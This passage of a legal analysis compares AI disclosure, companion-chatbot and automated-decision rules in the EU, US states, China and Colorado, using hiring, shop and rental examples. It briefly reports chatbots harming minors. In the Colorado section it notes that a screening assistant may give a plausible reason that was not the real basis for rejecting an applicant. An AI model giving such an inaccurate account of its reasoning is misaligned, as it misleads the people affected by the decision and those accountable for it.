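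Low stakes can't explain the clinicians' exemption, because a wrong diagnosis can kill and the same software may be high-risk under product safety law while needing no AI notice. The European exception assumes only that professionals know a machine produced the recommendation, whereas the FDA's exemption for decision support assumes they can check its basis.

### One hiring tool with two interfaces

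Suppose a company sells software that compares CVs with a job description and ranks the applicants. In the dashboard version, a recruiter opens a page and sees the top five names with their scores. In the chat version, the recruiter asks an assistant for the best five and gets the same names and scores in a message. In both versions, the recruiter decides whom to interview.

Both versions are high-risk, regardless of how the ranking reaches the recruiter. The European Commission's draft classifies an almost identical tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision, even though recruiters can override them. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks does not apply, since ranking evaluates the candidates. Scoring people's suitability from their personal data is also profiling, which would rule out the exemption anyway.

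They may differ under the disclosure test. The dashboard probably falls outside Article 50(1) because it is back-end decision support and its user only sees the output. This is less certain if the recruiter can adjust the criteria and watch the list change, because the tool is then responding to a person. The European Commission does not say how responsive a display can be before using it counts as interaction.

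The chat version clearly interacts with the recruiter, so its provider must make sure the recruiter knows that the assistant is AI. This duty may not apply, however, because the Commission considers the use of AI obvious in an internal assistant for trained, AI-literate staff, and it gives human resources as an example. The chat interface therefore adds at most a short notice to the recruiter.

Applicants never interact with the assistant, so the chat version gives them no notice under Article 50(1). In both versions, Article 26 will require the employer to tell them that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. This notice is the more useful of the two for applicants, because they would otherwise have no way of knowing about the system.

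The result changes if the software talks to applicants. The Commission's draft mentions a system that scores spoken answers and could interact with applicants through an on-screen avatar. Applicants must then be told at the start that the interviewer is AI, and must also receive the employer's notice once the high-risk duties apply. The two notices contain different information, but the employer and provider can combine them. If the system also inferred nervousness from an applicant's face or voice, it could violate the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. The comparison with the dashboard is inexact because this version has a different user and conducts the interview as well as scoring it.

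| Hiring tool | High-risk | Notice under Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|
| CV ranking on a dashboard | Yes | Probably none |
| CV ranking through a recruiter's chatbot | Yes | To the recruiter, unless the AI is obvious |
| Avatar that interviews and scores applicants | Yes | To the applicant |
| Chatbot that only schedules interviews | No, exempt | To the applicant |
| Automatic check of professional licenses against a register | No, exempt | None |

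The scheduling chatbot is exempt from high-risk status because scheduling is a narrow procedural task that has no influence on who gets the job. But it needs a notice if it arranges the time with the applicant, because it then interacts with that person directly. The ranking dashboard is high-risk because it can end an applicant's chances, but it doesn't need this notice because it doesn't interact with applicants.

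For now, the timing favors applicants with less at stake. An applicant who arranges an interview through a chatbot has had a right to an AI notice since August 2026, while one whom a dashboard ranks last will have no right to the Article 26 notice until December 2027. The wait could be longer if the employer's dashboard was already on the market by then and its design does not change significantly. In the meantime, data protection law imposes its own information duties.

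Adding a chat window to an existing ranking tool might end that grace period, because it could count as a significant change of design. Neither the Omnibus nor the draft guidelines settle whether it does. If it does, the provider would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, even if the model's rankings stayed the same.

Conversation also makes the scheduling tool's exemption less secure. An applicant might ask the chatbot whether their experience suits the job, and a general language model may well answer. If the provider designed the chatbot to pass such assessments to the recruiter, its task would no longer be purely logistical, because it would be helping to evaluate applicants.

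### Is a notice enough?

One objection is that Article 50(1) requires very little. According to the European Commission, a single prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, and it can read "You are interacting with an AI system." The provider does not have to make the answers more accurate, test them or have anyone supervise them. People may also stop reading such notices, a problem the Commission acknowledges as "banner blindness." The FDA's advisers heard the same objection to warnings on therapy chatbots.

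The duty is somewhat stricter than the sample sentence suggests. A provider cannot hide the notice in its terms and conditions, rely on an invisible watermark, or merely call the system an "assistant." The notice "Services on this website use AI" is too general. The system must also disclose that it is AI when somebody asks what it is or seems confused about it. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, conversations with children, and companion apps that users may grow attached to.

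The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros, that is 60 million euros. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies.

The better defense of Article 50(1) is that it has a limited purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* describe the aim as helping people avoid deception and "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI." A customer who thinks a human specialist has read their complaint may trust the reply too much. A one-sentence disclosure can correct that mistake at almost no cost to the provider. The disclosure duty was not meant to replace the high-risk rules or consumer law, and complying with it does not make a system lawful in other respects.

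However, calibrated trust is an ambitious aim for such a notice. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system more where it is reliable and less where it is not. People who are told that a system is AI learn where an answer came from, but not how likely it is to be right.

Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 about baggage and 20 about refunds. It gets 5% of the baggage questions wrong (four errors) and 30% of the refund questions wrong (six errors). If the standard notice prompts customers to check 20 answers at random, they will find about two of the ten errors. If they know that the chatbot is weakest on refunds and check those 20 answers instead, they will find six. The notice might persuade customers to check some answers, but it doesn't help them choose which ones.

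On this reasoning, Article 50(1) is a sensible way to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, but it protects them only weakly against relying on the machine too much. How far such notices change people's behavior is an empirical question. The weakness matters least for the interviewing avatar, because the high-risk rules will also require risk management and human oversight. It matters more for a companion app, because companionship is not on the Annex III list. Unless the app does something else that is high-risk, such as reading emotions from a user's voice, the Act may require little more of its conversations than a notice. Non-binding guidelines add some reminders.

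## Chatbot disclosure and companion laws in US states and China

The idea that machines should have to identify themselves is older than the EU's disclosure duty. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Walsh (2015) proposed a law to stop people from mistaking machines for humans. The name refers to Alan Turing, who in 1950 suggested testing a machine by whether it could pass for human, and to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to carry a red flag in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh thought the Act had restricted cars more than safety required, but he agreed with its premise that the public has a right to a warning while it adjusts to a new technology.

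Walsh proposed that designers build autonomous systems so that people were unlikely to mistake them for anything else, and that each system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent." He counted as autonomous any system with some freedom to act independently, so a self-driving car might have to carry special plates or flash a magenta light even though it held no conversations. The duty also applied between machines. If you sent a bot to negotiate the price of a car and the dealer used one too, the dealer's bot would have to identify itself to yours.

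Walsh's other examples included online poker, where most players would want to know if an opponent was a computer, and Apple's voice assistant Siri. When he asked Siri whether it was human, it replied that it was an assistant and added, "That's all that matters." Few people were fooled at the time, but he worried about young children and people with dementia. He accepted that the rule had drawbacks, since a machine posing as a person might make interactive fiction more engaging or, more controversially, provide better company for the elderly. He also thought society might repeal such a law once AI systems became normal.

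Legislators have since adopted the duty to identify a machine, but mostly with other triggers.

### Bots that sell or campaign

California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to deceive that person about a message's content and thereby encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability.

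The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, automated. An account can break this law without a conversational interface, for instance by posting 500 campaign messages under a false human identity and never answering a reply. But the law doesn't cover a chatbot that pretends to be a person only to keep somebody company, because it isn't seeking a sale or a vote. Violations are also hard to prove because the law requires intent, and a company can argue that it gave its sales bot a human name only to sound friendly.

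Under Maine's 2025 law on AI in consumer transactions, a business that uses a chatbot or other computer technology to deal with consumers must give a clear notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise believe they were dealing with a human, whatever the business intended. Humanlike presentation can therefore trigger the duty by itself. For example, two shops might use the same software to answer questions about orders. The first calls it OrderBot and gives it a robot icon, while the second calls it Emma and adds a photograph of a woman and short pauses for "typing." The second shop probably has to give a notice, while the first may not.

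Under Utah's general disclosure law, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked when the interaction is high-risk, for example when a system collects health or financial information and gives personal advice that someone could use to make an important decision. This second requirement depends partly on the stakes, which is unusual for a disclosure duty.

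In Utah, the operators of OrderBot and Emma have the same duty if a customer asks what the bot is, assuming both bots use generative AI. In California, only Emma's operator is likely to violate the bot law, and only if it meant to deceive customers into buying.

### What counts as a companion

These laws do little about harms that can occur even when people know they are talking to a machine. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes Juliana, a girl in Colorado who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. Chat logs on her phone showed that chatbots from Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to AI characters, had introduced her to sexual content she had not asked for. The company settled with her family and several others in January 2026. By September, NPR had counted at least 75 US lawsuits over alleged harms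 from chatbots, many involving children.

Companion chatbot laws respond to such cases, but legislators first have to define what counts as a companion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) distinguishes among definitions based on a system's capabilities, its behavior, or its maker's intent.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines companion chatbots by their capabilities. A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use in ordinary language, that gives "adaptive, human-like responses," and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs," which includes showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship across conversations. A conversational interface is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to be covered. The definition does not require the maker to have intended companionship,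 or any particular user to have formed a relationship.

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025 and defines the systems it covers mainly by their behavior. It applies to AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship by remembering past sessions and preferences to personalize the exchange, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The word "designed" also makes coverage depend partly on intent, so the categories overlap.

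Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect in 2027, is closer to California's SB 243. NPR reports that chatbot bills in several states, including Washington and Oregon, were largely modeled on the California law. In the comparison by Tobey and colleagues, Washington is among the majority of states that cover only chatbots with humanlike features that sustain relationships over multiple interactions.

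The main intent-based example is the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would cover systems designed or marketed to simulate companionship or an emotional relationship. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader than any of these. They start from conversation itself and apply to a bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction," subject to exceptions.

A general-purpose chatbot that nobody advertises as a friend, but to which many people confide, shows how much the choice matters.

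| Definition | Example | Main test | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | California SB 243 | Could it meet social needs and sustain a relationship? | Probably covered |
| Behavior | New York Article 47 | Does it remember, ask about feelings unprompted and discuss personal matters? | Depends on its design and behavior |
| Intent | GUARD Act (bill) | Did its maker design or market it for companionship? | Probably not covered |
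| Conversation | Nebraska's law | Does it simulate human conversation? | Covered unless an exception applies |

Under an intent test, a company might avoid coverage by removing the word "companion" from its advertising, provided the product's design doesn't contradict the new wording. Under New York's test, it could have the chatbot ask about feelings only after users raise the subject, which at least changes the product. A capability test is the hardest to avoid, because a good language model can usually sustain a personal conversation whether or not its maker wants it to. It can therefore also cover tutoring tools and wellness apps that people don't generally regard as companions.

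### What the companion laws require

The best-known duty is to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but its terms vary. Under SB 243, operators must notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's Article 47 requires a notice to users of any age at the start of an interaction and every three hours afterward. Washington's law also requires providers to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user.

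In a session lasting four hours and 15 minutes, a rule that requires a reminder every three hours produces one reminder after the initial notice. A South Carolina bill that the Future of Privacy Forum describes had intervals of an hour or 30 minutes, which would produce four or eight. More reminders may help some users notice how long they have been talking, but users may also learn to dismiss them.

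Crisis duties are more demanding. In California, operators cannot let a companion chatbot engage with users without a crisis protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for making referrals. They must publish the protocol's details and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Oregon's law goes further by requiring providers to draw on clinical best practice in deciding how the chatbot should respond to users who keep expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm after a referral.

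The Future of Privacy Forum reviewed bills in early 2026 and criticized most of their safety measures as reactive. Many of the bills required a referral once a user expressed distress, but none required software that automatically ends risky conversations or limits session length. However, ending a conversation could harm a distressed user who has nobody else to talk to at that moment.

Most of the state laws require providers to take reasonable measures to protect minors from sexually explicit content and manipulation. Tobey and colleagues' examples of manipulation are offering points or rewards for continued use and discouraging a child from asking adults for help. These duties usually apply when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia both require providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, but Georgia requires this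 only in proportion to the risk that a minor could reach features that may produce sexual content.

SB 243 lets people who suffer an actual injury from a violation sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. Article 47 leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

### New York's ban on acting like a friend

New York went beyond notices in October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law banning companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids as Some* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits chatbots from suggesting that they are real people with emotions or opinions, or that they have an actual relationship with the child. It also bans flattery, sexually explicit material and messages that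 encourage secrecy. The attorney general can seek damages, the destruction of data, or a shutdown of the chatbot.

This law regulates humanlike presentation more directly than any of the rules on cars, medical software or hiring tools. Suppose two companion chatbots use the same model to help a 15-year-old practice French. One ends a session with "That's all for today," and the other with "I'll miss you." Only the second is likely to break the law, because it suggests that it has emotions. Telling the child at the start that the chatbot is AI would not solve the problem, because the ban concerns what the chatbot does afterward.

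Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories were broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A tutor that tells a child "great question" may be encouraging or flattering, and "I think your second sentence is stronger" could count as an opinion. A cautious company might make its chatbot less pleasant for minors or exclude them.

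### How many states, and what Congress has done

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws on September 1, 2026. Two of them have since made their regulation stricter, California in September and New York in October. The California law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed, requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit. Nine of the twelve laws, including Washington's and Oregon's, do not take effect until 2027, so there is little experience yet of how they work.

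More states are likely to follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year, up from 98 in 34 states in the group's earlier analysis.

Congress had passed no equivalent law by late October. Besides the GUARD Act, federal proposals include the SAFE Bots Act, which would set requirements for chatbots that interact with minors. House members added it to a wider children's bill, the KIDS Act. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. States can also use older laws against chatbots. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes, alleging that it harmed children and deceived adults. Such claims do not depend on whether ChatGPT meets the definition of a companion.

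### Customer service, productivity and games

All the companion laws except Hawaii's make exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions. The first of California's three exceptions covers a bot that is "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance.

A general-purpose chatbot that summarizes reports and also discusses a user's loneliness is not used "only" for productivity. But the statute doesn't specify whether a few personal conversations are enough to remove the exclusion, or whose use counts if a company deploys a bot for customer service and customers treat it as a friend. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many bills leave this problem unresolved, for example by not specifying that an exclusion depends on the system's primary purpose.

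New York's law does refer to primary purpose. It excludes systems that their makers primarily design and market to provide efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. This test is easier to apply, but it also gives the maker of a general-purpose chatbot a stronger argument for exemption. The maker can show that it advertises the product for help with work, even if millions of people use it for emotional support.

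These details have attracted lobbying. NPR found that the technology industry had heavy input into many state chatbot bills, and that some enacted in 2026 contain language that will exempt most of the most popular chatbots. The case for some exclusions is reasonable, since a bank's chatbot shouldn't need a suicide protocol to report an account balance, but it is much weaker for a product that people regularly use to discuss their mental health.

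California's exclusion for video games covers only bots that are a feature of a game and can reply only about that game. They must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to maintain a dialogue on topics unrelated to the game. A shopkeeper in a fantasy game with 40 scripted lines easily qualifies, but one run by a language model might not if a player can get it to talk about being bullied at school.

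The third exclusion covers stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or produce outputs likely to cause an emotional response. A speaker that sets timers is exempt, but if its maker adds long-term memory and a more affectionate personality, it may become a companion chatbot even though it looks the same and still sets timers.

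### China's measures

China's rules on companion services, though called "interim" measures, are final and have been in force since July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them on April 10, 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 articles into Japanese.

Article 2 covers services that provide the public in China with continuing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support, by using AI to imitate a natural person's personality traits, patterns of thought and style of communication. The services can use text, images, sound or video. A system that sounds human but only answers factual questions is outside the definition because it does not provide emotional interaction.

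Article 6 of China's measures encourages the orderly use of AI companion services in areas such as child care and companionship for older people. But Article 10 forbids providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction, and Article 8 prohibits them from pleasing users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 8 also bars content that endangers national security or violates "core socialist values," so the measures extend China's general controls on speech to AI companions.

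Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user to watch the time. If they find signs of excessive dependence or addiction, they must also say prominently, such as in a pop-up, that AI generated the conversation. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to prolong the conversation.

The crisis duties go further than a referral to a hotline. If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to collect contact details at registration. This could save someone whom a hotline message would not reach, but the possibility that a private conversation will lead to a call to a relative might discourage some people from being honest.

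Minors may not use virtual relatives or virtual partners. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services, and providers must identify minors and move them into a special mode or take other measures. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending. For users of all ages, a provider generally needs separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from their chats.

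Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator when they launch it or add humanlike features, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check for these assessments. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers the measures unlikely to reach providers based abroad, because the text does not mention such providers, while China's broader generative AI rules do.

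China's fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a serious violation can bring a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if it endangers life or health and causes harm. Thirty violations at California's statutory minimum would cost about as much as that maximum. Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, which is a more serious threat to a large company than the fines.

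Two Chinese scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures need clearer definitions and should separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. They also object to identifying vulnerable users by a single criterion and would consider a person's mental state. A depressed 35-year-old may be at greater risk from an AI companion than a healthy 70-year-old, but the measures provide special protections only for minors and older people.

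### A shop assistant that remembers its customers

Companies outside the companionship business may still build something close to a companion. Before SB 243 became law, Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* about a hotel's virtual concierge that guests like so much they keep talking to it and perhaps book a longer stay.

Suppose a sports shop has a chatbot called Nora, whose first version finds a customer's order, remembers the customer's shoe size and recommends a replacement pair. The customer service exclusions in California's and New York's laws fit this version well. China's measures don't cover it either, because remembering a shoe size is not emotional interaction.

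The shop then makes Nora warmer. Nora asks how a customer's marathon went, remembers that she was running in memory of her father, and asks a week later how she is coping. Nora can now plausibly meet social needs and sustain a relationship, as SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot requires. The shop would reply that it still uses Nora only for customer service, since friendly conversation helps sell shoes. That argument is reasonable while the conversation keeps returning to running gear, but much harder to make if customers talk to Nora about grief every night and the shop encourages them.

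The second version appears to show all three behaviors in New York's definition, because it remembers, asks an unprompted emotional question and discusses personal matters. If the shop turned off the unprompted questions, Nora would probably fall outside the definition, even if it still answered warmly when customers raised personal matters. Otherwise the shop would have to rely on the exclusion for systems used solely for customer service.

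China's exclusion helps the shop less. Article 2 exempts smart customer service, work assistants and educational tools only if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. Once Nora provides that interaction, it loses the exemption, even if the shop calls it customer service. California, by contrast, can exempt a bot with every feature of a companion because of how it is used.

The simpler disclosure laws treat both versions alike. Maine requires a notice if a reasonable customer might mistake Nora for a human. Utah requires an honest answer when a customer asks whether Nora is human, provided Nora runs on generative AI. Neither law requires the shop to do anything about the customer's growing attachment.

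### Is a required notice compelled speech?

In the United States, the main constitutional objection to these laws is that they force companies to speak, while the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak. The Future of Privacy Forum says that requiring recurring disclosures, or reports to the state about suicidal statements, may be compelled speech. FIRE, a free speech group, argues that the First Amendment protects both developing and using chatbots, and is particularly concerned about blanket age verification, rigid time limits and lockouts.

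The objection is strongest when a chatbot is part of a creative work. Someone writing a ghost story with an AI character may not want a reminder every three hours that the character is software. In its complaint against Minnesota's warning labels for social media, the trade group NetChoice (2026) relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, a Supreme Court decision about a website designer, to argue that a government cannot dilute a speaker's expression with its own preferred message.

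The usual reply comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The notice "You are talking to AI" is short, true and undisputed. A warning that social media harms mental health is easier to challenge because the science is contested. An operator can also put the AI notice in a banner outside the story, so the chatbot can stay in character.

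This reply works best for laws such as Maine's, which require a notice only where someone might be deceived. It is less convincing for a reminder every three hours to an adult who already knows the chatbot is AI. To justify such reminders, a state would need another reason, such as discouraging excessive use, and would have to show that they help.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked California's requirements that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. SB 243's annual report must include the number of crisis referrals and a description of protocols. These disclosures are less likely to force a company to take a position on a controversial subject.

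New York's list of unsafe features faces a different problem because it restricts what a chatbot can express. Flattery is lawful between people, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors on First Amendment grounds. New York can argue that it is regulating a product's design, not its ideas. Courts' response to that argument depends partly on whether they regard a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at that early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide. The case settled before a higher court could consider the question.

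The closest rulings on laws passed to protect young users concern social media, and they differ. NetChoice has asked the court to block Minnesota's law "too," citing an earlier case, now on appeal, over a warning label for minors. In August 2026, however, a judge refused to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A companion chatbot also adapts to its user, but it composes new sentences instead of ranking other people's posts, so a company defending one would have a stronger free-speech claim.

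## Colorado's two 2026 laws, one on decisions and one on conversation

Colorado's legislature passed one law on automated decisions and another on chatbots in its 2026 session. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, and belong to the same part of the state's consumer protection statute, where each has a section numbered 6-1-1708. Different legislatures or legal traditions therefore can't explain why the two laws apply to different systems.

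### The 2024 act

Colorado had earlier covered both subjects in one statute, SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act. Most of its duties concerned high-risk systems, meaning AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is about whether, or on what terms, someone can get something important, such as a job, home, loan or medical care. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

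The act did not normally treat technology as high-risk if it communicated with consumers in natural language to give information, make recommendations or answer questions, and was subject to a use policy against discriminatory or harmful content. But this exclusion did not apply if the technology, when deployed, made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A chatbot that helped a landlord choose tenants would probably have been high-risk, regardless of its use policy.

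A separate section required businesses to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The duty applied regardless of the stakes, so it covered a chatbot that recommended films as well as one that handled loan applications. Like the EU AI Act, the 2024 act had separate triggers for decisions and interaction.

SB 24-205 was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

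### SB 26-189: notice, explanation and review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The bill's main duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending and financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Medical devices under FDA oversight are exempt.

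To materially influence a decision, an output must be more than a minimal factor in it and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. A landlord who weighs a tenant score alongside references and pay slips is probably still subject to the act.

This trigger depends on how a business uses an output, whereas high-risk status under Annex III of the EU AI Act depends on the system's intended purpose. A Colorado landlord who buys screening software but never looks at the scores owes applicants no notice, because the software does not influence any decision.

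The act also exempts software that only summarizes or organizes information for a person to review, as long as it produces no inference that materially influences the decision. A single message can take a chat assistant outside this exemption. A landlord might ask it to summarize five reference letters, which is exempt, and then ask which applicant sounds most reliable, which probably isn't.

Before using the technology, the landlord must give applicants clear notice, which can be a prominent link near the application form. If the decision goes against an applicant, the landlord has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The landlord must also explain how the applicant can find out more, including which product was involved and what personal data it used. These duties cover rejections and much worse terms, such as a deposit so high that the applicant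 is likely to lose the apartment.

The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the landlord must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and cannot simply defer to the system's output.

The attorney general must adopt rules on the explanation and review duties by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, dated August 11, 2026, is a joint draft for both laws. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23 and accept comments until at least October 26, the date set for the hearing. The final rules may therefore differ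 from the August draft.

The draft would require fairly specific explanations, so a landlord could not just cite "internal standards." If a risk score led the landlord to double someone's deposit, the landlord would have to disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, and the data behind it. A landlord who could not accurately explain why the technology influenced the decision would violate the act.

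The draft also sets strict rules for human review. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology, would normally have to be someone other than the original decision-maker, and would have 45 days to respond. The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and applies this presumption to housing.

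In one of its examples, a property manager refuses to renew a tenant's lease because the system counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. Running the system again wouldn't help, because it would still lack the investigation's result, so the reviewer must look at the tenant's own evidence.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, businesses usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, unless they violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants cannot sue under SB 26-189, though they can still sue under existing discrimination law.

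### The exclusion for chatbots

SB 26-189 also has an exclusion for chatbots, but its terms differ from those in the 2024 act. The exclusion covers technology that gives consumers information, recommendations or other content "in natural language or other means readily understood by an average consumer," if it meets two conditions. The technology must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit people from using its content in such a decision. The General Assembly did not change this wording between the bill's introduction and its enactment.

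The exclusion depends mainly on a tool's intended use. Although it mentions natural language, a conversational interface is neither necessary nor sufficient to qualify. An apartment-search tool that shows its suggestions as pins on a map could qualify on the same terms as a chatbot that describes them in sentences, but neither would qualify if its maker sold it to landlords for choosing tenants. Makers of general-purpose chatbots can meet part of the test by writing a suitable policy.

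### HB 26-1263: the Chatbot Safety Act

The governor signed HB 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, on May 29, 2026. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the act covers publicly accessible AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation and interaction.

The April version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) had eleven exceptions, including shopping and customer service tools, software that a company uses only internally, products designed and marketed mainly for business use, and chatbots limited to a narrow topic. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) added a twelfth for features inside other software, unless their design simulates emotional companionship or encourages emotional dependence.

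Humanlike presentation can therefore affect whether the act applies. Under the draft rules, the factors for deciding whether a feature simulates companionship would include whether users can give it a name, gender, avatar or backstory, whether it remembers past conversations, and whether it offers continual validation. A plain writing assistant inside a word processor would probably be exempt, but it might not be if its maker turned it into a character that remembered the user's troubles and offered constant reassurance.

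Operators must tell all users that the service is AI, have a protocol for responding to suicidal statements, and report on that protocol to the attorney general each year. They may not present a chatbot's output as a licensed professional's work. They must also estimate users' ages and give minors further protections, including measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence.

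The draft rules would require a notice to adults at the start of their first interaction each day, whenever they ask, and either every three hours or continuously on the screen. The text of a permanent on-screen notice for minors would have to be at least as large as any other text on the interface. A spoken notice would have to be louder than the conversation.

None of these duties depends on whether the chatbot influences a consequential decision. The act protects the person talking to the chatbot, while SB 26-189 protects the person the decision is about.

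Colorado also narrowed its general duty to disclose AI when it replaced one act with two. Under the 2024 act, a shop whose AI chatbot handled order updates and billing questions would have had to tell customers they were talking to AI, unless this was obvious. SB 26-189 contains no such duty. The Chatbot Safety Act probably doesn't cover the shop either, because the draft rules treat such tasks as a narrow topic if the chatbot cannot produce sexual content or discuss suicide.

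### One rental decision, three tools

Suppose a landlord in Denver rejects Sam, one of ten applicants for an apartment, after getting an unfavorable assessment from an AI model. The assessment could be a screening score, or a response from a screening assistant or a general chatbot.

If the landlord uses a score, SB 26-189 applies in full. The landlord must post a notice, explain the rejection to Sam and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The company that sells the score must give the landlord documentation on the score's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The Chatbot Safety Act does not apply because the score does not simulate conversation.

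If a screening assistant recommends against Sam in a chat window, Sam has the same rights. The definition of automated decision-making technology covers recommendations as well as scores, and the chatbot exclusion does not apply because the vendor markets the assistant for choosing tenants. The Chatbot Safety Act probably does not cover the assistant, which is a business product. Colorado therefore treats the score and the chat recommendation alike, whereas the EU's disclosure duty can apply differently to a hiring dashboard and a recruiter's chatbot.

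The assistant might still make it harder for the landlord to comply. A simple scoring model can list the factors that lowered Sam's score, but a language model can give a plausible reason, such as a short rental history, that was not the basis for its recommendation. The draft rules require the landlord to explain the principal reasons accurately, so the assistant's explanation may not be enough.

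In the third, harder case, the landlord pastes all ten applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks which applicants to reject, although the chatbot's terms prohibit this. The Chatbot Safety Act probably applies to the chatbot's operator, but its duties protect the landlord as a user. The operator would have to tell the landlord that the chatbot is AI, which the landlord already knows, but the Act wouldn't require it to tell Sam anything.

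| Tool | What Sam gets under SB 26-189 | What the landlord gets under the Chatbot Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
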